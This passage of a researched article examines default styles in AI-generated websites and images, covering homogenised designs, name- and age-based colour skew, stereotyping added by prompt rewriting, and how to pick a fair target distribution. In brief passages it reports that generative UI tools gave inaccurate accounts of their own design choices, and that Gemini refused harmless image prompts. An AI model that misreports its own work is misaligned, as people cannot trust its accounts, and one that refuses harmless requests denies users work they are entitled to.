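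In August 2025, Tailwind's creator, Adam Wathan, posted a joking apology for having made every button indigo five years earlier in Tailwind UI, a collection of example page parts. GradientsHub's *AI Color Trend* quotes him as blaming this for "every AI generated UI on earth also being indigo". This explanation is an anecdote, and nobody appears to have published a test of it, though West treats it as the known cause.

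To test whether Tailwind's examples cause the purple default, researchers could train two copies of a small language model on the same web code, but replace "indigo" with "teal" in the Tailwind examples for one copy. If that copy wrote teal buttons, the examples would be the cause. If it still wrote purple ones, the colour would have to come from elsewhere in the training data.

Other steps might also contribute. Human raters may have preferred purple pages during tuning. Some products also instruct the model to use Tailwind, as Google's prototype did, which makes the model more likely to use Tailwind's class names.

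### Telling a model to avoid its usual choices

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls the problem "distributional convergence". It says that inoffensive designs that work almost anywhere dominate web training data, and that a model without other guidance samples from these designs. This is a more general version of Wathan's explanation. It's plausible, but Anthropic doesn't support it with counts from its training data or with an experiment.

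Anthropic's remedy is an instruction of about 400 tokens that asks for distinctive typefaces, colours, motion and backgrounds, and lists choices to avoid. *Prompting for frontend aesthetics* (Rajasekaran, 2025) shows pages made with and without it for three requests: a landing page for project-management software, a blog post and an admin table. Anthropic reports that results improve immediately when a user tells Claude to avoid the typeface Inter. Inter therefore seems to be a default that users can easily override rather than a strong implicit preference. However, the evidence is a few pages that Anthropic chose itself.

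Anthropic found that when Claude was told to avoid Inter, it tended to use Space Grotesk, another sans-serif typeface, and the longer instruction now warns against that too. Ruling out one default can create another. Suppose a model uses Inter on 60% of pages, Space Grotesk on 16%, and many other typefaces on the remaining 24%. If an instruction rules out Inter and the other typefaces stay in the same proportions, Space Grotesk's share rises to 16 ÷ 40, or 40%.

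Anthropic's own advice may have contributed to the model's drift to Space Grotesk. A shorter, typeface-only instruction in the same article recommends it for pages with a "code aesthetic". The article doesn't make clear which instructions the model had when the drift occurred.

Something similar may have happened with Fraunces, a soft-looking serif typeface. Rajasekaran's guide recommended it in October 2025. By April 2026, the system instructions for Claude Design, Anthropic's design product, listed Fraunces among overused fonts, alongside Inter. In *Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat*, Valiukas found those instructions in the data that the product exchanged with the browser.

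Valiukas had Claude Design build one site, for a surf retreat, without specifying typefaces or colours. The result had serif headlines and a palette of bone, ink and terracotta. This may be an example of a newer house style with cream backgrounds and serif type. *WebViSE* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a system that gives models design techniques taken from existing websites, includes prompt text that rules out beige, cream and ivory as a substitute "safe" palette, probably because its developers had seen models use them that way. Neither source measures how common the style is, and Anthropic's two guides from 2025 don't mention it.

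Sun and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 5 for a World Cup page twice, once with a popular collection of general design advice and once without it. The two pages looked similar. This is only one example, but it suggests that general advice may affect newer models less than Anthropic's examples imply.

### Measuring how similar two pages look

Checking whether generated pages really look alike requires a measure of similarity, and different measures can give different answers for the same two pages.

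Suppose a bakery's page has a header, a row of three cards and a footer, with blue accents on 20% of an otherwise white page. A law firm's page is the same except that it has four cards and its accents are orange. The three studies of similarity discussed below use measures that work roughly as follows:

- **Layout.** Tree edit distance treats each page as a nested outline and counts the parts that someone would have to add, remove or change to turn one outline into the other. Here the answer is one card. The law firm's outline has eight parts (the page, the header, the row, four cards and the footer), so dividing by that number gives a distance of 0.125.
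- **Colour.** Earth mover's distance measures the least work needed to turn one page's colours into the other's, which is the amount of colour to change times how far it has to move on a colour scale. If blue and orange are 100 units apart, the distance is 0.2 × 100 = 20.
- **Overall appearance.** A neural network turns each screenshot into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the researchers compute the cosine similarity of the two lists. For this pair it might be 0.5.

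The Vendi score extends the third measure to a whole set of pages. It estimates how many completely different pages would be as varied as the set. In one version,

effective number = n² ÷ (sum of all the squared similarities)

where n is the number of pages, and the sum includes each page's similarity of 1 to itself and counts each pair in both directions. For the bakery and the law firm, this is 4 ÷ (1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 1.6. Two identical pages would score 1, and two pages with a similarity of 0 would score 2.

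The example pages are therefore nearly identical in layout but clearly different in colour. Measures of overall appearance are harder to interpret because the score depends on which visual features the neural network learned to detect, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that people would find the pages half alike.

### Five tools with the same requests

Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues (2026), in *Design Theater*, compared pages from five generative UI tools: ChatGPT, Claude, Firebase Studio, Vercel v0 and Bolt. They wrote 24 tasks, such as a website for a local business and a reservation form, and each tool made one page per task, for a total of 120. For each task, the researchers compared every tool's page with every other tool's page. They then averaged the distances for each pair of tools over the 24 tasks:

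| Measure | Most similar tools | Least similar tools |
|---|---|---|
| Overall appearance | Claude and v0 (0.119) | ChatGPT and Firebase Studio (0.151) |
| Colour | Claude and v0 (20.6) | Bolt and ChatGPT (39.7) |
| Layout | Bolt and Claude (0.181) | Claude and ChatGPT (0.211) |

Lower numbers mean more similar pages, but the three measures have different scales, so a colour distance of 20.6 can't be compared with a layout distance of 0.181.

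Imteyaz and colleagues conclude that the tools converge in appearance and layout but vary more in colour. They infer convergence from the narrow ranges of distances between tools for appearance and layout. But a narrow range only shows that all pairs of tools were about equally far apart, and the range would also be narrow if five tools made five completely different pages. To show convergence, the study would need a baseline for these distances, such as pages that five human designers made for the same tasks. The researchers acknowledge that they have no such baseline.

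The colour distance between Bolt and ChatGPT was almost twice that between Claude and v0, so some pairs of tools had much more similar palettes than others. But each tool made only one page per task, and two pages from the same tool might also have differed in colour.

The researchers told every tool to use only HTML, CSS and JavaScript, without outside libraries. This made the comparison fairer, but it may also have made the pages more alike. The rule also forbade Tailwind, so Tailwind's class names can't directly explain the similarities. A model could still have learned from Tailwind pages to prefer a certain colour and written it in ordinary CSS.

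The tools also described their design choices, but not always accurately. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully the pages contained the features described, the tools averaged 0.75. A confident explanation of why a layout suits a particular audience is therefore poor evidence that the tool adapted the page to that audience.

### Seventy-three businesses and one recommended tool

In *One Tool, One Taste?*, Boussioux, Zhao and Cho (2026) analysed 73 promotional websites that graduate students at the University of Washington made largely with the same tool. Each student chose a different real business, and these included taco trucks, a veterinary clinic, wedding photographers and an industrial contractor. The assignment strongly recommended the generative UI tool Lovable but allowed others, so the students may not all have used it.

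The students had a reason to make their sites distinctive, because the grading criteria rewarded original design and included an instruction to avoid a generic AI look.

Boussioux and colleagues took a screenshot of each full homepage, computed an embedding with the vision model DINOv3 and compared all 2,628 pairs. The average similarity was 22.8 on a scale where 100 means identical embeddings, but the median similarity between a site and its closest match was 49. The most similar pair, at 86, were the sites of two IT consultancies, both with a dark opening area and gradient accents.

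A clustering program put 64 of the sites into six groups. The largest, with 21 sites, had an opening banner above a grid of uniform cards and included two IT firms, a barber and an app for credit-card rewards. The other groups were airy pages with pastel colours, pages with an edge-to-edge photograph, menu-like pages with dishes, dense product catalogues, and pages with atmospheric photographs and serif type. The number of groups depends on the program's settings, and ranged from 3 to 12 across the 60 combinations the researchers tried.

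The type of business explained only part of the grouping. The agreement between business sectors and design groups was 0.20, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. Restaurants often got the menu-like design, but every large group included several sectors.

The Vendi score for the 73 sites was 12.0. Boussioux and colleagues describe this as roughly a dozen distinct designs, but the score means that the average squared similarity was about 1/12 and isn't a literal count. They compare it with an effective number of 21.6 for the types of business and conclude that the designs were only about half as diverse as the businesses. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the business figure treats any two types, such as a café and a restaurant, as completely different, while the design figure counts partial similarities.

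The result also depends on how much of the page the screenshot shows. The score was 24.2 for only the part visitors see before they scroll, so much of the similarity seems to lie further down, in the repeated sections that many visitors may never reach.

### Fonts and colours on the students' sites

Colours and typefaces were easier to compare than overall appearance. On average, neutral colours such as white, black, grey and cream covered 63% of a page. Only 54 of the sites had a vivid accent colour:

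| Accent colour | Sites |
|---|---|
| Warm or earth tones | 28 |
| Blue | 11 |
| Red | 6 |
| Green | 5 |
| Teal | 3 |
| Yellow | 1 |

No site had an accent colour that was counted as purple. The look that Anthropic described in late 2025 had either become less common in these models' output or never been typical of this kind of site. Students may also have avoided purple because they knew it as a sign of AI. The counts include colours from photographs, so pictures of food could account for some of the warm tones.

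Inter was still common, but mostly for body text. Of the 72 sites whose typefaces the researchers could check, 36 used it that way. For headings, 24 used Playfair Display and 12 used Cormorant Garamond, both serif typefaces. The serif headings and warm accents resemble the newer style described in the sources on Claude Design and WebViSE. However, two thirds of the sites had a dark opening area, so a cream page with serif headings was not the standard result.

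### Did the students notice the similarity?

In a survey, the students rated their own role in the work at 67 out of 100 on average, with higher scores meaning that they, rather than the AI, had led. They rated the quality of their sites at 6.1 out of 7. Neither rating was noticeably correlated with how much a site differed from the others (0.06 and 0.13, respectively).

Boussioux and colleagues conclude that the students couldn't tell how generic their sites were because each saw only one site. This is a reasonable explanation, but the survey never asked whether they thought their sites were original, and a student could rate a site as excellent while knowing that it looked ordinary. The survey, with 57 or 58 responses per question, was also too small to rule out a weak relationship.

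The students' written reflections and recordings give some indirect support. In 48 of 78 blog posts, students discussed originality or the generic look of AI designs, and many described how they had tried to avoid it. But in nine recorded work sessions, originality came up in only 15 of 440 spoken judgements about the AI's output. Students mostly commented on whether the page worked and looked good. They also said some things aloud that they never typed, such as a wish to avoid AI-generated images. An AI model did the first labelling of these recordings, and the researchers hadn't finished checking it by hand.

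The study can't show that Lovable caused the similarity. The students had the same instructor, examples and grading criteria, and some may have seen each other's sites. Promotional pages for small businesses also tend to be similar, whoever makes them. The study had no comparison group of sites from another tool or from human designers.

### Why colour can vary between tools but not within one

Imteyaz and colleagues compared different tools and found that colour varied more than layout. Boussioux and colleagues found that colour converged even more than layout, but they compared sites made mostly with one tool, so both findings can be right.

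Suppose tool A makes 90% of its pages indigo and 10% orange, while tool B does the reverse. Two pages from the same tool will have the same colour 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), while two pages from different tools will match 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9). Someone comparing pages across the tools would see a lot of variety, even though someone who always used tool A would see mostly indigo.

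Default colours can easily differ between tools because a developer can change a whole palette with a few lines in the system instructions, as Google's researchers did. Layout is harder to change that way. Most pages need a heading, navigation, some content and a way to contact the owner or buy something, and models from different companies were trained on many of the same websites.

The students' sites fit this explanation, since groups of sites with the same layout often included both dark and light ones. Of the 21 sites in the card-grid group, 16 were dark and 5 were light. But nobody has tested the explanation directly by giving several tools the same large set of requests and comparing the pages both within and between tools. The two studies also measured colour differently and used different kinds of requests.

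### When the user's name and age change the page

The colour a tool uses most often can also depend on who seems to be asking. Entezami and Endres (2026), in *Biased or Personalized?*, used GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 to generate 800 websites, half of them personal websites and half online shops. Within each task, the prompts differed only in the first sentence, which gave the user's name and age, such as Emily, 24, or Robert, 71.

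The 20 personas were divided equally among young women, young men, older women and older men, with the young aged 16 to 25 and the older aged 66 to 75. Each model made ten sites for each persona and task, always in a new chat without stored information about the user.

The researchers labelled the colours in a sample of 120 personal websites by hand. The table shows how many of the 15 sites per model and group had a given colour. A site could have several:

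| Model and colour | Young men | Older men | Young women | Older women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, dark blue | 9 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1, green | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, dark blue | 14 | 15 | 4 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, purple | 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, green | 2 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

None of the 60 sites for men were pink or purple, but DeepSeek used purple on two thirds of the sites for young women. Someone who tested it only with men's names might think it never used purple.

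Every personal website was a single scrolling page with a coloured header followed by sections, but the choice of sections varied. Only 10 of the 120 sites had a photo gallery, and all 10 were for older people. Of the 58 sites with a contact section, 37 were for older people, 15 for young men and 6 for young women. The models may have associated contact details with a greater risk for young women, but the study didn't test any explanation.

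For the online shops, a program extracted colours from the code of all 400 sites. Purple was again most common for young women, and blue was more common for men. Green was spread more evenly than on the personal websites. The automatic count is a useful check on the personal website results, because those sites display their owners' names and the person labelling the colours could probably tell which group each site belonged to.

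The experiment gives good evidence that the name and age caused the differences, since the rest of the prompt stayed the same. It has a few limits, though:

- There was no version without a name and age. The results don't show which group's pages are closest to what the models produce by default.
- Each group had only five names, and several sites came from each one. If a model associates a particular name with a colour, that can look like an effect of age or gender.
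- Both models are now old, and newer ones may respond differently.

The prompts didn't ask for a colour that suited a man or a woman, so the association between gender and colour came from the models. Whether it's reasonable to adapt a page to someone's age is a separate question, especially when that person has mentioned it.

Entezami and Endres also watched 20 people make personal websites with their own ChatGPT accounts. Sixteen specified a colour scheme, and another gave a general direction such as warm and light. The three who didn't mention colour all got blue and white, and kept it. Half the participants had first spent seven minutes sketching their ideas on paper, and six of these ten made sites with several pages. Seven of the ten who hadn't sketched kept the first layout ChatGPT gave them, usually a single scrolling page. The groups are small, but the result suggests that people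 are more likely to replace a default when they've thought beforehand about what they want.

### Websites were already becoming more alike

Websites were becoming more alike long before language models wrote them. In a 2021 study, Goree and others compared representative websites from 2003 to 2019 and interviewed designers. The sites became more similar after 2007, and the distance between layouts fell by more than 30%. Goree and others attributed part of this to shared code libraries, frameworks such as Bootstrap and the need to make pages work on phones. Imteyaz and colleagues cite this study, as do Boussioux and colleagues.

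A set of similar AI-generated pages isn't enough to show that AI made the web more uniform, because small businesses that used a template ten years ago may also have ended up with a large photograph, three cards and a contact form. The figures from Goree and others can't serve as a baseline for the newer studies, because they come from different websites and a different measure of similarity.

The causes are also hard to separate. Models learned today's conventions from websites that were already converging. A product can then add its own templates and system instructions, and users may ask for familiar designs. *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) maps the stages at which such influences can enter, but doesn't measure how much each stage contributes. It also mentions a minimalist layout that models justified as a Japanese preference, even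 though Japanese websites are often dense with information.

### How much comes from the model itself?

The closest evidence comes from an experiment that used language models without a website-building product. For *Mine, Sample, Render*, Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic (2026) wrote 100 requests for web pages and supplied the text and images for each page. They used GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 to generate ten pages each per request. The average Vendi score for the pages' appearance, which estimates the number of distinct designs in each set of ten, was 2.4 for GPT-5.5 and 3.2 for Kimi K2.6, out of a possible 10.

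Some similarity was inevitable because all ten pages had the same text and images. To see whether more variety was possible, Triaridis and colleagues used a language model to list design features in a collection of 10,000 web pages. A program then drew a random combination of these features for each new page, based on how often they occurred together in the collection, and added it to the request. The score rose to 4.1 for both models.

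The models could therefore produce more varied designs for the same content than they did by default. When the features came from 484 more realistic web pages, the score was 3.5 for GPT-5.5 but stayed at 3.2 for Kimi K2.6.

This experiment shows that pages can be quite similar even without a product's templates. It doesn't show how much of the similarity the model added, because the researchers didn't compare its pages with ones people had designed from the same content. The collection of 10,000 pages can't provide that comparison, since those pages were also synthetic.

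A study that separated the causes would need to give the same set of business descriptions to several groups:

- a language model on its own
- the same model inside a website-building product
- a different model inside the same product
- people using ordinary templates
- professional designers working from scratch.

If pages from the first two groups differed in similarity, the product's templates or instructions would be responsible. A difference between the second and third groups would point to the model. The two human groups would show how much similarity comes from templates and how much from the conventions that designers follow anyway. Boussioux and colleagues plan a similar comparison, with designers' sites from before generative AI and sites made with template builders, but haven't yet carried it out.

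Even this wouldn't show whether a model's designs are more uniform than its training data, because outside researchers can't examine the training data of most models that people now use to build websites.

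## Prompts rewritten before the image is made

A product's instructions can change how a generated website looks, and prompt rewriting can similarly change a generated image. The language model that expands a request can choose attributes the user left open, and the user usually doesn't see the rewritten prompt.

### Why products rewrite prompts

Many people type short requests, but more detailed prompts tend to produce more striking pictures. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes how the company tuned GPT-4 to turn vague requests into detailed prompts for the image model. The rewriting also enforced rules by removing the names of public figures, describing branded objects in generic terms and giving people specific attributes.

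Rewriting can also resolve an ambiguity. OpenAI's developer documentation gives the example of a grey tabby cat hugging an otter "with an orange scarf", which doesn't specify which animal wears the scarf. The rewritten prompt puts the scarf on the otter. It also makes both animals cute and friendly, which the user hadn't asked for.

Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) report in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* that users typically can't turn off prompt rewriting. Some providers return the rewritten prompt to developers through their programming interfaces, but the ordinary web versions don't show it.

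### From two words to 120

Urman and colleagues collected thousands of rewritten prompts. When they sent "a couple" to Google's Imagen 4, the rewriting step produced about 120 words. These are the attributes it added:

| Attribute | Added value |
|---|---|
| Gender | A man and a woman |
| Hair | His short and dark, hers long and brown |
| Clothes | Light blue linen shirt and khaki shorts for him, white sundress for her |
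| Pose | Embracing |
| Expression | Smiling at each other |
| Place | A beach with gentle waves and wet sand |
| Time and light | Sunset, with a golden glow |
| Sky | Orange, pink and purple |

For this picture, the rewriting step specified a man and a woman but not their age, skin colour or ethnicity, so the image model determined those.

DALL·E 3's rewriting step expanded "a family" to include an East Asian mother, a white father, and three children described as Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern. This was probably because OpenAI had tuned the step to describe more diverse people.

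A language model can also add stereotypes without any such tuning. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025), the language model Qwen2.5 expanded prompts that named only an occupation. It described a cab driver as a man with a weathered face and a home health aide as a woman in her late 40s. Park and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the problem and don't report how often it occurred.

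### How rewriting treats different countries

Urman and colleagues wrote 280 short English prompts about everyday subjects, such as "a living room", with 20 for each of 14 topics. They also made versions of each prompt that named a place, in a language used there, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian. These versions covered 31 combinations of place and language, across 15 languages, and brought the total to 8,960 prompts.

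They sent all the prompts to DALL·E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026. For GPT-Image-1.5, they could choose which language model rewrote the prompts, and they used GPT-5.4 nano, a small one.

The first measure, which they call markedness, shows how far naming a place moves the rewritten prompt away from the version without a place. Like the comparison of website screenshots, it uses embeddings, this time of the two rewritten prompts:

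markedness = 1 − cosine similarity of the two embeddings

The United States had the lowest average in all three systems, at 0.21 to 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom at 0.24 to 0.35. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, had the highest, at up to 0.47. Urman and colleagues conclude that the systems treat the US as closest to the default.

Language may explain part of the range, because the American prompts and the baseline were in English and the Finnish prompts weren't. It can't explain why the US scored lower than the UK, but that difference is small. The study also doesn't show how much two rewrites of the same prompt would differ by chance.

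High markedness isn't necessarily a fault, since a living room in Finland should differ from one in Mexico. The second measure therefore looks for a narrow vocabulary that the rewriting step applies to every subject. It starts with the words that the step added often for one place but rarely for others:

flattening = (prevalence + spread) ÷ 2

Prevalence is the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive in this way. Spread is the share of prompts that received at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words. Suppose a system adds 1,000 different words to its Swiss prompts, 180 of them distinctive, and at least one of the top ten appears in 224 of the 280 prompts. Prevalence is then 0.18, spread is 0.80 and flattening is 0.49.

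The real Swiss scores were above 0.48 in all three systems for prompts in German, French and Italian. The highest score was 0.55, for Finland with prompts in Swedish. In these Swiss and Nordic cases, only 15% to 22% of the added vocabulary was distinctive, but the top ten words appeared in 77% to 96% of prompts. The US, Germany and Romania had the lowest average scores.

Urman and colleagues say that their formula penalises an imbalance between prevalence and spread, but it is a plain average, which doesn't. Values of 0.18 and 0.80 give the same score as 0.49 and 0.49. Switzerland's score comes mostly from spread, so the two parts are best read separately.

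In the third step, the researchers read the 20 most distinctive words for each place and judged whether they matched stereotypes. The words included "snow" and "birch" for Finland, "chalet" and "fondue" for Switzerland, "pyramid" and "sphinx" for Egypt, and "sombrero" and "mariachi" for Mexico. In one rewritten prompt, an Australian opposition politician stood in front of the Sydney Opera House with a koala in the foreground.

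This step is the most subjective, and residents of these places didn't rate the words. A search for distinctive words will turn up emblems for almost any country; DALL·E 3's American list, for example, included "eagle", "picket" and "baseball". The stronger evidence of stereotyping is that some of these words appeared regardless of the subject. Snow, for example, appeared in Finnish prompts about advertising and politics.

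Refusals left some gaps in the data. DALL·E 3 refused 72% of the political prompts about mainland China and 50% of those about Russia, compared with less than 17% for the English-speaking places. GPT-Image-1.5 refused fewer, and Imagen 4 refused none.

### Does the new text change the picture?

Across the three products, an average of 33% to 46% of the words that were distinctive in descriptions of a place's pictures were also distinctive in its rewritten prompts. That overlap doesn't show which pictures would have looked different without the rewriting, because an image model might draw pyramids for Egypt even if the prompt didn't mention them.

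Urman and colleagues therefore used two image models that have no rewriting step, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2 dev. They gave each model both the original prompts and GPT-Image-1.5's rewritten versions, and kept all other settings the same. This part covered the English prompts for the US, the UK, Australia and India. A vision-language model then described the pictures, and the researchers counted words in its descriptions. These are some of the results for FLUX.2:

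| Place and word | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| UK, "union" (as in Union Jack) | 11.7% | 40.1% |
| UK, "rain" | 0% | 8.8% |
| Australia, "desert" | 0% | 14.3% |
| India, "kurta" | 7.8% | 16.7% |
| US, "suburban" | 1.8% | 12.9% |

This comparison supports a causal claim because the same image model drew both sets of pictures from the same requests. FLUX.2's associations with Australia and any tendencies of the model that described the pictures could influence both sets. Only the wording of the prompt differed, so a consistent difference between the sets must come from the wording.

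The image models also produced stereotypes from the original prompts. For India, these were bindis and dhotis, and the rewritten prompts added marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

The researchers also compared descriptions to measure how much each place's pictures differed from pictures whose prompts named no place. Rewriting increased this difference for all four places in FLUX.2 and for all but India in SDXL. But the largest increase in FLUX.2 was for the US, where rewriting added few distinctive words. The measure may therefore partly reflect added detail of any kind, so the word counts are better evidence of stereotyping. A third set of prompts, with equally long but culturally neutral additions, would have separated the effect of stereotyping from that of added detail.

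A smaller test on Switzerland compared translated prompts, English prompts and rewritten English prompts. Rewriting introduced words such as "lederhosen" and "fondue", while changing the language mostly introduced unrelated words such as "billboard" and "stovetop". This suggests the effect isn't limited to English-speaking places. Neither test covered rewriting in DALL·E 3 or Imagen 4, or showed what GPT-Image-1.5's own image generator would draw from the original prompts.

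### System prompts that shape the request without rewriting it

A language model can influence a picture without rewriting the prompt. In Qwen-Image, for example, a language model converts the user's prompt, together with a fixed system prompt, into the numbers that guide the image network. The system prompt is a request for details such as colour, shape, size and texture, and doesn't mention people.

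Park and colleagues tested whether such instructions affect who appears in the pictures. Their benchmark has 1,024 prompts, ranging from plain occupations to long descriptions. They generated ten pictures per prompt with each of eight models, and a vision-language model labelled gender, age, ethnicity and appearance. The bias score is 0 when the labels are evenly spread and 1 when they are as skewed as possible.

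For two of the models, they also removed or replaced the system prompt. The table shows the bias scores for the 256 prompts that name only an occupation:

| System prompt | Qwen-Image | SANA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The model's usual one | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| None | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| A fixed instruction to be fair | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| An instruction written for each request | 0.804 | 0.746 |

Removing the usual system prompt lowered the scores by less than 2%. Park and colleagues ran each version once, so differences this small may be due to chance. Across the whole benchmark, SANA's gender score rose slightly without the prompt, from 0.906 to 0.916. The usual system prompts therefore explain little of the skew in these two models, although the paper gives them a prominent role.

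Replacing the system prompt had a larger effect. In the most successful version, which Park and colleagues call FairPro, the language model first identifies stereotypes the request might evoke, then writes a new system prompt for it. The fixed instruction to be fair made both models' scores slightly worse. Similarly, in IMPLICIT-Bench, rewriting prompts worked best when the rewriter knew the stereotype. In SANA, FairPro reduced a measure of how well images match their prompts from 0.275 to 0.262.

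Park and colleagues also argue that models with a built-in language model are more skewed than those with older text encoders. The averages support this, but the models differ in many other ways, including their training data. The ranking also depends on the labeller. With GPT-4o as the labeller, FLUX.1 Kontext, which has an older encoder, scored higher (0.886) than SANA 1.5 (0.859), which has a built-in language model.

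To see where skew might enter, the researchers had the language model write out its interpretation of neutral prompts. The people in these texts matched those in the pictures on 64% of demographic attributes. Some agreement would occur by chance. If the texts and the pictures each independently showed men 75% of the time, they would agree on gender in 62.5% of cases.

### Deliberate changes, from DALL·E 2 to Gemini

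Developers have also used this layer to change defaults on purpose. In July 2022, OpenAI announced a technique for DALL·E 2 that worked "at the system level" when a prompt such as "firefighter" described a person without specifying race or gender. That year, OpenAI also corrected DALL·E 2 during training, because filtering explicit pictures out of the data had produced models that sometimes drew fewer women.

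Afterwards, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds, according to OpenAI's internal evaluation. OpenAI didn't give percentages for any group or explain how the technique worked. NBC News' *No quick fix* says users suspected that the product randomly added words such as "female" or "Black" to their prompts.

OpenAI was more open about DALL·E 3 in 2023. In an early trial, most of the people in the pictures looked white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's rewriting to describe more diverse people. (In its 2025 tests, DALL·E 3 drew mostly men. The trial pictures came from users' own requests, which may often have asked for women.)

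Tuning the instructions modestly raised the score on OpenAI's internal test of how well rewritten prompts matched the company's goals, from 60.8 to 64.0. Adding a second rewriting step raised it as high as 77.1, but OpenAI launched the simpler version to keep the product fast.

OpenAI also described cases where rewriting went too far. Rewriting added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman to a prompt about tiny potato kings. In another example, adding the word "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man in a park changed the scenery as well as the man. The company warned that rewriting could change a prompt's meaning and introduce biases of its own.

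Google's Gemini app failed publicly in February 2024, three weeks after it began generating pictures of people. It drew Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and apparently refused to draw white people, Gizmodo (2024) reported. Google then paused the feature.

Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explained that Google had tuned the app to show a range of people, for example when someone asked for football players, but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Raghavan added that the model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts.

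A simple rule can cause the first problem. Suppose a product adds varied ethnicities whenever a prompt doesn't specify one. The rule would apply to "a German soldier in 1943", even though the date and the uniform make most of the added ethnicities implausible. Google hasn't said whether Gemini used such a rule, and Raghavan didn't say in his post whether the tuning affected the rewriting step or another part of the app.

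Both companies had chosen variety as the goal for unspecified people, which is itself a disputed choice.

### What providers document now

According to OpenAI's developer documentation, a chat model automatically revises prompts "for improved performance" when it calls the image tool. The documentation doesn't list the rules for these revisions or explain how the model handles people whose gender or race the user didn't specify.

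Prompt rewriting has continued even though OpenAI began building image generation into its language models in 2025. In 2026, GPT-Image-1.5 and Google's Imagen 4 still returned rewritten prompts. Researchers can also lose access to these prompts. Urman and colleagues had planned to include xAI's system, but from about March 2026 it returned an empty field instead of the rewritten prompt.

### Defaults of the model and defaults of the product

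When a product rewrites prompts, its default combines two sets of probabilities:

p(attribute | user's prompt) = sum over all rewrites of p(rewrite | user's prompt) × p(attribute | rewrite)

In the earlier example of a doctor, rewriting the prompt halved the share of men. Rewriting can also strengthen a default. If the rewriting step specifies a man and a woman for nearly every request for "a couple", nearly every picture will probably show a man and a woman, even if the image model alone would produce more varied couples. An audit of the image model alone would miss both effects.

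An audit of the image model alone can also miss a default that exists only in the product. Raghavan described the Gemini app as separate from Google's underlying models, and the app's image feature used Imagen 2. Someone who tested Imagen 2 without the app's additions would probably have seen few images of Black Nazi soldiers.

Auditors need to send each request through the whole product and get a new rewrite every time. If they saved one rewrite that turned "a couple" into "a man and a woman on a beach" and made 100 pictures from it, every picture would show that scene. They should also record the date, because a provider can change the rewriting instructions without releasing a new model.

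To find the cause, an auditor has to repeat the test without the rewriting step, which outsiders often can't do. OpenAI's current products may allow a partial version of this test, because developers can either send a prompt directly to GPT Image 2.5 or have a chat model such as GPT-6 Astra call it. An auditor could run the same prompts both ways and compare the pictures, as long as the direct route leaves the prompts unchanged.

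## What the correct default would be

A default is skewed only relative to a target, as the audit of CEO pictures showed. Researchers often take the target for granted. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field and found audits that aim for equal shares "without a well-justified target".

### One occupation under six targets

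Refuse collectors are a useful test case because the large majority are men and there is an official statistic on the gender split. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1955 to date*, an average of about 127,000 people in the US worked as refuse and recyclable material collectors in 2025, and 12.7% of them were women.

Suppose six developers choose different targets, and a user asks each of their products for "a photo of a refuse collector":

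| Target | Men in the long run | Chance that four pictures all show men |
|---|---|---|
| US labour statistics | 87% | 57% |
| Statistics for the user's country, if men do 70% of the job there | 70% | 24% |
| Equal shares | 50% | 6% |
| Widest variety within each set of four | 50% | 0% |
| What this user probably wants, if most users expect a man | 100% | 100% |
| Ask first | Depends on the answers | Depends on the answer |

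The first three rows assume that the model draws each picture independently. The fifth assumes that the developer knows nothing about this particular user.

### Why one picture can't match a distribution

A picture of one refuse collector shows a man or a woman, so a target of 87% male can only apply across many pictures, and most users never see that many.

If each picture independently has an 87% chance of showing a man, all four pictures in a set will show men 57% of the time (0.87⁴). About 34% of sets will contain one woman, and about 8% will contain two or more. A user who gets four men can't tell whether the model matches the statistics or never draws women. The user would need 22 pictures to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one woman if the model does match them.

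A product can also plan the set of pictures as a whole. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, built a system that multiplies each group's target share by the number of pictures and rounds the result. If the target for women is 13%, a set of four should have 0.52 women, which rounds to one. Women then make up 25% of all pictures, almost twice the target. In a set of three, the result is 0.39, which rounds to zero, so the set includes no women. A product could keep the long-run share at 13% by putting one woman in 52% of its sets of four, but the other 48% would show only men.

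Judging each picture separately makes the skew worse. Suppose 87% of collectors are men, and a model earns a point whenever the gender it draws matches that of a randomly chosen collector. A model that draws men 87% of the time earns a point in 77% of cases (0.87 × 0.87 + 0.13 × 0.13), while a model that always draws a man earns one in 87% of cases. A developer who rewards the best guess for each picture therefore trains the model to draw only men.

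Writing the target distribution into a language model's instructions may not help much. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) adds to the evidence that language models struggle to sample from a distribution, even when the prompt states it. One of its tests asks a model to write a single image prompt about a person in a coat. Gender and ethnicity should match US census shares, height should follow a bell curve, and the coat should be one of seven equally likely colours. If each request is a separate conversation, the model can't see its earlier choices and balance them. An ordinary random-number program could draw these attributes instead, and the language model would only have to write the prompt.

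### Matching the workforce

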